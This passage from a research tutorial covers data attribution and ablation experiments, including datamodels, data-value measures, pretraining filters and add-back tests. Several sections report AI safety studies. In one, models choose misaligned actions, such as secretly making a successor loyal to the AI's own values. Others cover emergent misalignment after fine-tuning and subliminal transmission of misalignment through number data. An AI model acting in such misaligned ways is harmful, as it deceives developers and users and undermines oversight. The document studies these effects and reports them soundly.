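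Ilyas and colleagues tested this reasoning in a linear regression simulation where they controlled how many training points shared each feature. Datamodels with a low α were better at predicting the effect of removing large groups, and those with a high α were better for small groups. On real images, changing α also changed which training images had the largest weights for the same target. A weight is therefore an average effect at a given α, and researchers who report one should say which α they used.

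### Subsets unlike the ones sampled

People usually want to know what would happen if they removed some examples from the full dataset. A datamodel fitted at α = 0.5 has no data on this, because every subset it was fitted to contains only half of the examples. Ilyas and colleagues therefore tested the predictions by removing images from the full dataset and retraining. They removed between 10 and 1,280 images at a time, chosen in several ways, and averaged over 20 runs for each removal. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on FMoW.

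The researchers then looked for cases where the predictions would fail. Removing images with zero weight had almost no effect, as predicted. When they removed up to a fifth of the training set, the predictions became less accurate but still correlated strongly with the results. Accuracy also fell, though the method did not fail, when they used another attribution method to choose the images and when they used the weights to predict the behaviour of a different network architecture.

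These results are encouraging, but they come from image classifiers and mostly from small removals. A correlation would also be perfect even if every predicted effect were twice the true one. Anyone who needs the size of an effect, or wants to remove a large group of closely related examples, should retrain without the examples in question at least a few times. Ilyas and colleagues did this before claiming that a prediction would flip.

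### Shapley and Banzhaf values

Economists faced a similar problem long before there were datamodels. If a team earns a sum together, how much of it is due to each member? The answer depends on who else is in the team, so the usual solutions average a member's contribution over many possible teams. In machine learning, the members are training examples, and the earnings are usually the accuracy of a model trained on them. An example's marginal contribution to a subset S is

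U(S with the example) − U(S),

where U is the accuracy after training. Three measures of an example's value average this quantity differently:

- Leave-one-out uses only one S, the whole training set without the example.
- The Shapley value, from 1953, takes the average for each size of S and then averages over all the sizes, so that small, medium and large subsets count equally.
- The Banzhaf value, from 1964, gives every possible S the same weight. Almost all subsets of a large dataset contain close to half of it, so these dominate the average.

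At α = 0.5, the difference between runs with and without an example is therefore close to the example's Banzhaf value, if both use the same measurement. Feldman and Zhang relate their estimator at that fraction to the Shapley value, but the average over all subsets that they describe is the Banzhaf value. Ilyas and colleagues show that averaging such differences evenly over all values of α from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value. For the three images, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same (2.0, 1.0 and −0.5) because the only interaction is between a pair. They can differ when three or more examples interact.

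In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) ask which measure of data value is most robust to randomness in training. They calculated values for CIFAR-10 images five times, changing only the training seeds. The average rank correlation between repetitions was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value, so an image's rank in one repetition barely predicted its rank in another. The values of mislabelled images also overlapped heavily with those of correctly labelled ones.

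To compare the measures in theory, Wang and Jia define a safety margin, the largest disturbance to the accuracies that can never reverse the order of two clearly different examples. They prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of any measure in a broad family that includes the other two. The proof covers the worst possible disturbance and doesn't use the actual distribution of training noise, which they found hard to analyse even for a very simple regression, so it doesn't show how many runs a particular experiment needs. The Banzhaf value also has a practical advantage, since every run can contribute to the estimate for every example. They show that no other measure in the family has an equally efficient estimator of this kind.

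The Shapley value may still suit payments to data owners, because Shapley values add up to the total the data earned, while Banzhaf values generally do not. This property is of little use for finding bad data, where only the ranking matters.

### The linear datamodeling score

Training on random subsets can also test attribution methods that involve no retraining. The linear datamodeling score measures how well a method's attribution scores predict the results of training on subsets. The researcher trains models on, say, 100 random subsets and records each model's measurement for a target. For each subset, she adds up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the measurements, usually averaged over many targets. Since the trained models don't depend on the attribution method, the same models can test any number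 of methods.

A high score is good evidence that a method has captured some real effect of the data, but it doesn't show that the predicted effects of particular removals are right. The datamodel weights for the three images (2.0, 1.0 and −0.5) rank all eight subsets correctly, so they score a perfect 1. The leave-one-out effects (1.6, 0.6 and −0.5) give the same ranking and also score 1, but they predict a drop of 2.2 for removing both cats, when the true drop is 3.0.

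A high score also doesn't guarantee that the examples a method ranks highest are the right ones. Each sum covers a large part of the training set, so many small effects may matter more to the result than the few documents someone is looking for. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* describes measures based on random subsets as proxies, and instead tests methods on invented facts whose source documents are known. TRAK, a widely used gradient-based method, found about 90% of the source documents when each fact had one, but fewer than 10% when each had 50. Random subsets would be a poor test of this kind of failure, because nearly every random half of the data includes some of the 50 documents, so the model would learn the fact anyway.

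Low scores are also hard to interpret. The datamodels for CIFAR-10 had a correlation above 0.99 in one comparison and 0.32 in another, a difference due largely to averaging and pooling. Scores are comparable only if they use the same α, the same measurement and the same number of runs per subset.

### Datamodels for language models

Every part of this method takes more compute with language models. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* considered datamodels and judged them computationally infeasible even for its own small models. Ilyas and colleagues used six runs per training image at α = 0.5. At the same ratio, 2.1 million documents would need about 12.6 million runs, and the memorization paper had 400 for each corpus. Far fewer runs might be enough if only a few documents matter for each target, since the L1 penalty exploits that sparsity, but 400 is very few for finding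 those documents.

Researchers could do most of the retraining on small models if training data affects small and large models in the same way. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) uses linear datamodels to study whether it does.

A datamodel can also use fewer weights, with one for each group of documents, such as a website or a subject, instead of one for each document. With 50 groups, a few hundred runs would provide several runs per weight. The datamodel could not distinguish between documents in the same group, but many practical decisions, such as whether to license a newspaper archive, concern the whole group.

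*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) varies how much of one kind of training target a model keeps, for instance 30% of the statements that name a country's capital, and fits a curve for how the related skill responds, rather than fitting weights to individual documents. The researchers fitted these curves to models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They then used them to predict, for six skills in models with 7 billion parameters, how much lower the overall loss would have to be before each skill appeared with thinned data than with the full data. The average error was 0.058 nats (the unit of the loss). In a similar experiment with chess, curves from models with up to 431 million parameters also predicted results for models with 1.28 and 3 billion.

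## Removing a whole source or kind of data

A datamodel with one weight for each group of documents needs hundreds of runs because it estimates many effects at once. Often people have a question about just one group, such as whether forum posts made a model rude, or whether stories about rogue robots made it more willing to deceive its users. Data ablation takes all the text of that kind as R and needs only two conditions, training with R and training without it, although each may need several runs.

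This makes data ablation the natural test for broad behaviour, where removing a single document would show almost nothing. As with a grouped datamodel, the result doesn't show which documents in the group mattered. It also depends on how the researchers define the group, how much of it they find, and what data replaces it in training.

### Finding the documents

Removing "harmful text" could mean removing insults, instructions for making weapons or news reports about crimes, and each would be a different experiment. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would stay ignorant of biological threats if its training data contained no text about them. They defined such text using an existing collection of 24,453 scientific papers on the subject, and applied that definition to a pretraining corpus of about 410 million web documents.

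The researchers used two filters. The first, which takes less computation, is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from the papers. It flags every document that contains at least two of them. The second is a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples to recognise relevant documents. It can recheck the flagged documents and restore some of them. More than 90% of documents never reach the classifier, so the two filters together added less than 1% to the computation of a training run.

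A filter's recall is the share of relevant documents that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged documents that are relevant. On a test set that included web pages, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%.

Missed documents usually make the effect of R look smaller than it is. Suppose 4 million of the 410 million documents are relevant. A filter with a recall of 98% leaves 80,000 of them in the data, and a fact that appeared in 500 documents still appears in about ten. If ten are enough, the retrained model will still learn the fact, and the researchers may wrongly conclude that the removed documents had no effect. The measured recall can also be higher than the true recall. Nearly all of O'Brien and colleagues' expert-labelled documents were scientific papers, but the web also has lectures, news stories and exam questions, so they had a language model rewrite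 papers in those forms and added the results to the labelled set.

When a filter removes unrelated text by mistake, researchers credit R with that text's effect. The blocklist includes terms such as "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells", which are common in harmless biology. On its own, it removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. When the researchers removed only the flagged documents that the classifier scored above 0.5, the share fell to 0.94%. By that standard, about eight in nine of the documents the blocklist removed were not about biological threats.

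*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) also used a blocklist, to test whether text about AI in the pretraining data affects how a model behaves when someone addresses it as an AI. The list flags a document for a single term such as "OpenAI", "HAL 9000" or "transformer", or for a combination such as "robot" and "dangerous". It matches terms regardless of context, so an article about electrical transformers would presumably be removed too. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data.

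Tice and colleagues aimed for a list that would catch all 230 documents about dangerous AIs and similar beings in a set they had labelled. Because they designed the list to catch those documents, a perfect score on them is weak evidence about recall on other text. Even if the list caught all 230 such documents in a fresh random sample, its true miss rate could still be just over 1%.

### What takes the place of the removed text

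If R makes up 10% of the data, deleting it leaves a tenth less to train on. Researchers usually fill the gap with some other text, T. The experiment then measures

f(S) − f(S without R, plus T),

which equals the effect of R minus the effect of adding T to the reduced data. Ideally T would have no effect on the behaviour.

The simplest choice is to add nothing in place of the removed data and train for fewer steps. The retrained model then gets less training overall, and it may lack the behaviour only because it is a weaker model. Developers gradually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, over a run. They have to compress that schedule to fit the shorter run, or training will end before the steps have become small.

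Repeating some of the remaining text keeps the training run the same length. Tice and colleagues filtered their pretraining corpus down to 453.5 billion distinct tokens, then brought it up to 500 billion by repeating randomly chosen documents that had passed the filter. This probably does little harm, since only about one in ten of the remaining documents is repeated.

Repeating a small share of the data many times can do much more damage. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) devoted 10% of the training tokens to repeated documents and varied how many times each was repeated. The loss on new text was highest at an intermediate number of repeats, about 155 for a model with 344 million weights. With that many repeats, the model did no better than one trained without repeats using two-thirds as much computation.

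Larger models reached their worst point at fewer repeats. Extending the trend to a model with 6.9 billion weights puts the worst point at about eight repeats, although that model is twenty times the size of the largest one tested. If the trend holds, a researcher who fills a 50-billion-token gap by repeating a 6-billion-token collection eight times could weaken the retrained model and mistake the damage for an effect of removing R.

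Replacing the removed data with new text avoids repetition, but any new text will affect some measurement. Replacing biology papers with ordinary web pages, for example, reduces the amount of science that the model reads. O'Brien and colleagues addressed this in midtraining, a short final stage of pretraining on higher-quality text. For one model, they replaced the removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved. This kept the share of scientific text similar, so the comparison came closer to isolating the effect of the text about biological threats.

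In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) filtered out harmful documents without replacing them. They left the documents in the batches but excluded their tokens from the loss, so no training step pushed the model towards predicting them. The filtered and unfiltered runs therefore had the same batches in the same order. But the harmful documents made up 5.5% of the tokens, so the filtered model still learned from less text, as it would in a shorter run.

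### Removing an equal amount at random

Researchers can check how much these side effects matter by removing an equally large random part of the data, handling the gap in the same way, and training again. Any change in behaviour then comes from losing that much text of any kind, from the replacement, or from run-to-run variation. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers flatter the user, and that one wants to know whether self-help books are responsible (the numbers are invented):

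| Training data | Flattering answers | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 30% | |
| Without self-help books | 18% | 12 points |
| Without random part A | 28% | 2 points |
| Without random part B | 31% | −1 point |
| Without random part C | 27% | 3 points |

The random removals lowered the rate by 1.3 points on average, so the best estimate of the effect specific to removing self-help books is 10.7 points rather than 12.

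The random removals also give a rough test of significance. If self-help books were no different from other text, removing them would cause the largest of the four drops one time in four by chance. With 19 random removals, this would happen one time in 20. Few researchers can pretrain that many models, but three random removals are enough to show whether 12 points is far outside the usual range.

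The random part should match R in number of tokens, not number of documents, because a book is much longer than a web page. Drawing it from similar text is even better. Removing scientific papers probably harms a model's performance more than removing the same number of tokens from shopping sites, so a fair control for an ablation of papers on viruses would remove papers on other subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues released no model trained with data removed at random, and Tice and colleagues list none. Each run took between 15,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours, and both teams used their computation to vary the data in other ways. Some of those variations can partly replace the random-removal control.

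### Testing the two models

Many of the behaviours people care about appear only after post-training, so both versions of the model have to go through the same post-training. Otherwise, a difference between the assistants could come from pretraining or post-training.

The same post-training can still suit one version better than the other. Minder and colleagues added short comments to pretraining documents, written in the voice of an assistant with good values. They then fine-tuned all their models on conversations in which the assistant comments in a similar way. When they used conversations that did not match the comments, the pretraining data helped less. The effect of pretraining data on the finished assistant therefore depends on the post-training data.

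The test of behaviour needs as much care as the filter. O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge of biological threats with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions with four options each. Picking the longest answer every time gets 46% of these questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three other language models all picked the right answer to 405 of the questions without being shown the question. A model with no relevant knowledge could do well on such a test, which would hide the effect of the filter. The researchers discarded those 405 questions and kept the other 868. They also used a version in which the model assigns a probability to each answer separately, without being shown the other options, and the most probable answer counts as its choice.

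Tests of general ability help rule out the possibility that the retrained model is worse at everything. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the unfiltered model averaged 0.49 on seven standard tests and the filtered model averaged 0.48, so overall weakness is unlikely to explain a large difference in their behaviour.

### An experiment with knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, including 50 billion in midtraining. The table compares the model trained on unfiltered data with two of the four trained on data filtered in different ways. General ability is the average score on four standard tests.

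| Filter, in both stages | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering lowered the scores in the middle column to about chance, with little change in general ability. The last two rows also suggest that harmless documents removed by mistake caused little of the drop. Adding the classifier spared many of these documents, and in midtraining it roughly halved the number removed, but the filtered models scored almost the same on biological threats. If losing ordinary biology had caused much of the drop, keeping more of it should have raised the scores.

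The researchers also considered whether filtering had removed practice with multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge. They fine-tuned the unfiltered model and one of the filtered models on nearly 99,000 such questions about other subjects. Both improved by about two points, and the gap between them remained.

A model can also contain knowledge that its answers don't show, so the researchers tried to bring it out by fine-tuning the models on up to 305 million tokens of papers about biological threats. The filtered models were harder to retrain than models in which post-training had suppressed the knowledge, which suggests that the filtered models had never learned it. They could still answer questions well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, so they lacked the facts but not the ability to use them.

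O'Brien and colleagues trained one model per filter setting, so their error bars reflect repeated attacks on the same models rather than repeated training. All four filtered models scored between 34% and 37% on the multiple-choice test, so the drop does not depend on a single unusually low-scoring filtered model. But they trained only one unfiltered model, and if it scored unusually high by chance, every measured difference would be too large.

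This removal experiment supports the claim that the removed text was a cause of what the unfiltered model knew about biological threats. Ablation is well suited to this kind of knowledge, because it comes from a small and distinctive part of the data. The researchers suspect that filtering works less well for general tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require precise knowledge.

### An experiment with a tendency

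Tice and colleagues studied such a tendency by writing 4,174 questions that put an AI in a difficult situation and offer it two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning that it goes against what the AI's developers or users want. In one example, the AI is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to its own values. Their models were the same size as those of O'Brien and colleagues and were trained on a similar amount of text. Besides removing text about AI, they made two models by adding about 1% synthetic documents to the unfiltered data. One model's documents showed AIs choosing the misaligned action in situations like those in the questions, and the other's showed them choosing the aligned action.

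The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions that had matching synthetic documents. The last column shows results for models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After post-training | After post-training, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
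| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 13% | 9% |

Before post-training, removing text about AI lowered the model's rate of choosing misaligned actions by 14 points. On 1,503 questions without matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 22%. This supports the claim that ordinary text about AI raised this rate.

The filter also removed neutral and positive text about AI, so the result does not show that stories about bad AIs were responsible. The model with added misaligned examples is a more direct test of that idea, but the evidence from it is weaker. Its rate rose by six points on the questions that matched the documents and did not rise on the others.

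The unfiltered model was also more likely than the others to choose an option because of its position. The researchers asked every question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. Position bias therefore pulls a score towards 50%, and it may account for some of the gap between 45% and 31%. The unfiltered model's pretraining checkpoint also came from a different project, *Deep Ignorance*, so its training may have differed from the filtered model's in ways unrelated to the text about AI.

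After post-training, the effect of the filter shrank from 14 points to four. Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition, and their standard errors of one to two points reflect differences between eight versions of the prompt. A four-point gap between two single runs could well be due to chance. The gap also depended on the prompt, and was almost ten points when the researchers told the models only that they were AI assistants.

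The aligned examples had a much larger effect, which remained after post-training and extended to questions without matching documents. These results support the claim that adding such documents is enough to make this kind of model choose aligned actions more often. They do not show that existing models' aligned behaviour comes from similar text.

Fictional stories with admirable AI characters did much worse than the synthetic documents, perhaps because they were less like the test questions.

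The misaligned examples raised the rate of misaligned choices before post-training, but afterwards the model trained on them chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered model. When the researchers added such examples only in midtraining, the rate stayed high after post-training, at 45%. Finding this required testing the models after post-training as well as before, and adding the documents in more than one way.

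### Adding text in measured amounts

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a similar reversal with toxic text. They trained models with about a billion weights on C4, a collection of cleaned web pages, and added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive language. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models with different seeds at each percentage, for a total of 12.

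Testing several amounts of a kind of data is more informative than a single comparison, since it can show whether an effect grows steadily, levels off or reverses. Li and colleagues trained models on data with different shares of 4chan text, and the models trained on more of it produced more toxic output. When the researchers steered the models away from toxicity by shifting some of their internal activations as they generated text, toxicity first fell as the share of 4chan text increased, then rose again at higher shares. Their explanation is that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress without disturbing anything else.

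To test this, they trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of each of the model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. The classifiers were more accurate on average for a model trained with 25% 4chan text than for one trained with none (p = 0.0002). The p-value comes from comparing the many attention heads of two models, so it does not show that the difference would recur with new seeds. The second seed at each step gives some protection against a lucky run, but two runs give only a rough idea of how much results vary.

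The researchers kept the amount of clean text constant, so the runs with more 4chan text were also longer, by up to 28%. Some of the changes, such as the improvement in general knowledge with moderate amounts of 4chan text, might have come from training on more text of any kind. Adding the same amount of polite forum posts would test this, and would help separate the effects of toxicity from those of other features of forum posts, such as slang and short replies. As it stands, the experiment supports the claim that adding 4chan text made the models more toxic by default and, up to a point, easier to steer away from toxicity.

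Minder and colleagues added data to test whether its timing matters. Their main models had 3 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens. The assistant-style comments averaged 53 tokens and appeared in about a tenth of the documents, making up 0.55% of the training text. One model trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another only in midtraining. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers showed the second model the commented documents again in midtraining but computed the loss only on the comments. Both models therefore learned from the same tokens, but in a different order.

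The model trained on the comments throughout chose risky actions less often in moral dilemmas that its training had not covered. Its answers also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, whereas those of the other models, including the filtered one, favoured learning and creativity. The early and late comments had the same content, so comparing them supports a claim about the effect of timing. Adding the comments late worked at least as well as adding them early for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

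Removing every document that the researchers classed as harmful did not produce the same improvement on the dilemmas as adding the comments did.

The advantage of early over late comments on the dilemmas also depended on the size of the model and the amount of data. It was about four points for a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points for the larger one. An experiment on the small model alone would have made timing look much less important, so there is reason to be cautious about applying results from small models to large ones.

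### Changing only the fine-tuning data

When the suspected data belongs to a fine-tuning set, researchers can start from the same pretrained model each time and repeat only the fine-tuning. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning used about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 550 billion used in pretraining. Such short runs make it much easier to train several models per condition and try several control datasets.

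Controls matter here because fine-tuning on anything can change a model. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues tested whether their pretraining data would protect against this. They fine-tuned each of their four main models on three datasets in which the user asks an innocent question and the assistant gives subtly harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports.

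All twelve resulting models showed emergent misalignment, including those trained on many examples of aligned AIs. One of these, after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. None of the four kinds of pretraining data gave consistently better protection than the others.

Comparing each model before and after fine-tuning shows that adding the dataset caused the change. It doesn't show which feature of the dataset did so. For the medical advice, the following comparisons could narrow it down:

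| Control dataset | What a difference from the harmful dataset would show |
|---|---|
| Same questions, sound answers | The harmful content of the answers matters |
| Same harmful answers, but the user asks for wrong answers to use in a quiz | The apparent intention behind the answers matters |
| Harmless conversations on many subjects | Something about the medical dataset matters, but not necessarily the harm |

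The top row is usually the most informative, because the two datasets have the same subject, questions and number of examples, and ideally answers of the same length and style. The quiz version keeps the harmful answers word for word and changes only the request. If training on this version produced a well-behaved model, harmful text alone could not explain the change in behaviour.

Tice and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles the bottom row, though for a different purpose. They fine-tuned their finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the rates of misaligned choices stayed about the same. So further fine-tuning does not seem to cause broad misalignment by itself. The control is loose because the harmless dataset differed from the harmful ones in subject, format and size.

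Minder and colleagues built a more closely matched comparison for their own fine-tuning data. Their main set has 300,000 conversations in which the assistant's answers include comments like those in pretraining. The comparison set uses the same user prompts but keeps the original answers from the source datasets. Because the prompts are identical, any difference between models fine-tuned on the two sets must come from the answers or from chance.

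Starting every run from the same pretrained model removes one source of variation, but another model might respond differently to the same fine-tuning data. Tice and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in four models with different pretraining data, which makes it less likely that the effect depends on a peculiarity of any one of them. However, all four had the same architecture and size and were trained on mostly the same web text.

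## When removing data gives a misleading answer

A removal experiment can mislead even when the filter is accurate and the researchers have run enough seeds and controls. R may have contributed to the behaviour even if removing it changes nothing, and R may not have been the only cause even if the behaviour disappears without it. People often conclude otherwise because they read more into the experiment than it measures.

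### Two sources that replace or need each other

Suppose a model answers a question correctly, and two sources in its training data, A and B, might be responsible. If each source states the full answer, either one may be enough. If A names the town where a novelist was born and B says which country the town is in, the model may need both to name the country. Or each source may add half of the effect. The table gives the probability of a correct answer in each case, using invented numbers and assuming no run-to-run variation and no changes to the rest of the training data.

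| | Either is enough | Both are needed | Effects add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained on A only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Trained on B only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Trained on neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removing A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Effect of removing B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum of those two effects | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a model learned a behaviour from only two sources and either one is enough to produce it, removing one at a time shows no effect, which wrongly suggests that neither source mattered. If the model needs both, removing either one ends the behaviour, so the two measured effects add up to twice the total. A company that paid data owners by these leave-one-out effects would pay nothing in the first case and double in the second.

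Averaging over random subsets avoids these extremes but hides the difference between the cases. Suppose each source has a 50% chance of being in a subset. When either source is enough, runs with A always succeed, and runs without A succeed half the time, because half of them include B. When the model needs both, runs with A succeed half the time and runs without A never do. The difference between runs with and without A is 0.5 in both cases, as it is when the effects add up. A linear datamodel therefore gives each source a weight of 0.5 in all three columns. It correctly predicts a drop of 1 for removing both sources, but also predicts a drop of 0.5 for removing one, which is true only in the last column.

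Redundancy can also make sources look too important. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that two near-duplicates can each look highly influential, although adding both has about the same effect as adding one. Whether redundancy inflates or shrinks the sum of the individual effects depends on the starting corpus. In the first column of the table, adding either source alone to a corpus that has neither has an effect of 1, while removing either one alone from the full corpus has an effect of 0.

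Real datasets contain both patterns. In CIFAR-10, *ProxySPEX* (2025) found that very similar training images were redundant, and that some images of different classes had more effect together than separately. For one target image, Ilyas and colleagues found a set of near-duplicates when they fitted datamodels to random 10% subsets of the data, but not when they used random 50% subsets.

### Four conditions instead of two

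The way to tell the cases apart is to train under all four conditions: with both sources, with A only, with B only and with neither. This is a two-by-two design, and its main result is the interaction:

f(both) − f(A only) − f(B only) + f(neither).

The interaction is −1 when either source is enough, +1 when the model needs both, and 0 when the effects add up.

An interaction estimate combines four noisy averages, rather than the two in a simple difference. If the runs are independent and equally variable, it takes four times as many runs in total to reach the same precision.

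The interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the model is right 50% of the time with neither source, 90% with either one and 98.8% with both. The interaction is about −31 percentage points, so the sources look partly redundant. But each source multiplies the odds of a correct answer by nine, whether or not the other is present, so there is no interaction in log-odds. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results, particularly if the behaviour is close to 0% or 100% in some conditions.

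Each added source doubles the number of conditions, so 24 sources have 16.8 million possible combinations. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) try to learn the interactions between sources from a small sample of these combinations. Their datamodel adds up products instead of the single weights used in a linear datamodel, and these products can describe interactions among many sources compactly. If z is 1 for a source that is present and 0 for one that is absent, "both are needed" is the product z_A × z_B, and "either is enough" is 1 − (1 − z_A)(1 − z_B).

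They tested this on small models that had to chain several arithmetic steps. Some of the 24 groups of training data taught the same step and could replace each other, while groups that taught different steps were useful only together. After 1,024 training runs, the normalised error on new subsets was 0.669 for a linear datamodel and 0.071 for the best of the new datamodels. When they removed every group that taught one particular step, the new datamodel's error was about half that of the linear one. A datamodel with selected interactions of up to three groups also beat the linear one on random subsets, but its error on these joint removals was more than twice as large.

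Heidari and colleagues designed this task to contain strong interactions. But the gain was smaller when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on subsets of examples about sport and music. The datamodel explained 67% of the variation, up from 58%.

When hundreds of runs aren't feasible, it makes sense to start by removing all the plausible substitutes together. If the behaviour persists, no single member of that group was necessary either, unless some members cancel each other out. If it stops, the researchers can divide the group and test the parts. This method misses substitutes that nobody thought to include. And when either source was enough on its own, no number of runs can settle how much of the behaviour "came from" A. Crediting each source with half is a reasonable convention for dividing a payment, but the runs don't show that the original model learned half the behaviour from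 each.

### Necessity, sufficiency and adding data back

Removing data tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour ends without it. Data is sufficient if adding it to a corpus that lacks it produces the behaviour. When either of two sources is enough to produce the behaviour, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. If the model needs both, each is necessary but not sufficient. These labels hold only for a given corpus, because data that is sufficient alongside one set of documents may not be sufficient alongside another.

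The add-back test checks whether a source is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Researchers first remove every suspected source and confirm that the behaviour is gone. They then return one source at a time, in its original amount and as close as possible to its original place in training, and retrain. The amount matters because a large quantity of almost any text might produce a behaviour that the few such documents in the original corpus could not. If no source restores the behaviour alone, researchers can try pairs.

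Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tried both removing and adding data on OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights. They selected facts, such as the capital of France, that a model first got right at a particular early checkpoint, and changed the documents in the stretch of training just before that checkpoint. Then they repeated that stretch five times for each condition.

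They first replaced the 0.5% to 4.7% of documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris". Accuracy on the selected facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that type of question. When they instead replaced the 17% to 44% of documents that mentioned either half, the models did not learn the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

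Nadkarni and colleagues also ran the opposite test, moving documents that mentioned both halves of a fact from a later stretch of training into an earlier one. The models learned many, but not all, of the facts sooner. Documents that mention both halves are therefore a cause of fact learning, but they are neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient. The researchers suggest that the models may also have learned from earlier stretches of training, or by linking facts across several documents. They stress that a cause need not be the only cause, and that removing it need not reduce accuracy to zero.

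Changing training data can have a much stronger effect than removing it. Ilyas and colleagues could flip half of their CIFAR-10 predictions by mislabelling 35 well-chosen training images for each, whereas doing so by removal took up to 250 images each. A prediction may therefore survive every small removal and still be easy to flip by mislabelling a few images. Someone worried about sabotage should also test added or altered data, because testing removal alone would make the model look more robust than it is.

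### Text that survives the removal

Removing a passage but leaving a paraphrase of it tests only one of two sources. The same applies to translations. Deleting every English account of an event may leave a German one, and a multilingual model may learn about the event from that.

Filters based on wording are especially likely to give a misleading answer. Liu and colleagues tried deleting not only exact copies of sequences their model could recite, but also every passage that shared even a short run of tokens with one. The retrained model still completed some of the sequences word for word. The replacement text needs checking too. *Train Once, Answer All* removed 1,000 memorised sequences from a model's pretraining data and made sure that the replacement text contained none of them.

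The method of finding documents can change the answer considerably. Nadkarni and colleagues also tested school science questions, using two search methods. After training on the original data, the 1-billion-weight model answered 89.8% of the selected questions correctly. Replacing the documents found by BM25, which matches words, lowered this to 48.3%. Replacing those found by DPR, which compares numerical representations of meaning, lowered it only to 59.4%. Both scores were well above the 25% baseline, so neither search found everything the model was learning from.

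One response is to widen the filter in steps and retrain each time. If the effect keeps growing, the narrower filters were missing relevant text. If it levels off well before the behaviour disappears, the remaining behaviour probably has another cause. Each step needs its own random-removal control.

### Traits in data with no visible sign of them

All of these filters assume that a person or a program can recognise the relevant text. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) found cases where this assumption fails, and called the effect subliminal learning.

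The researchers instructed a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls, and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers, and kept 10,000. They then trained a "student", the same model without the instruction, on these answers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Students did not change in this way when their teacher had no instruction or was instructed to love a different animal.

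Misalignment spread too. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which made it broadly misaligned, and then had it generate numbers. They removed any answer containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to innocent questions about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only solutions that reached the right answer and that another model rated harmless. About 8% of the students' answers were still misaligned, again compared with less than 1%.

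The effect depended on the student and teacher having the same or closely matched base models. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably affect students based on other models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, but they reportedly started from the same weights. If the numbers had contained some subtle reference to owls, unrelated models should have picked it up too.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose a teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small shift Δ, and let J be the matrix describing how the model's outputs on the number prompts change with its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student minimises the squared difference, its first gradient step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The inner product of this step with Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which is never negative. So imitating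 the teacher on any prompts moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them. The argument does not hold if the two models start from different weights. It also guarantees only the direction of the change, and the change may be tiny.

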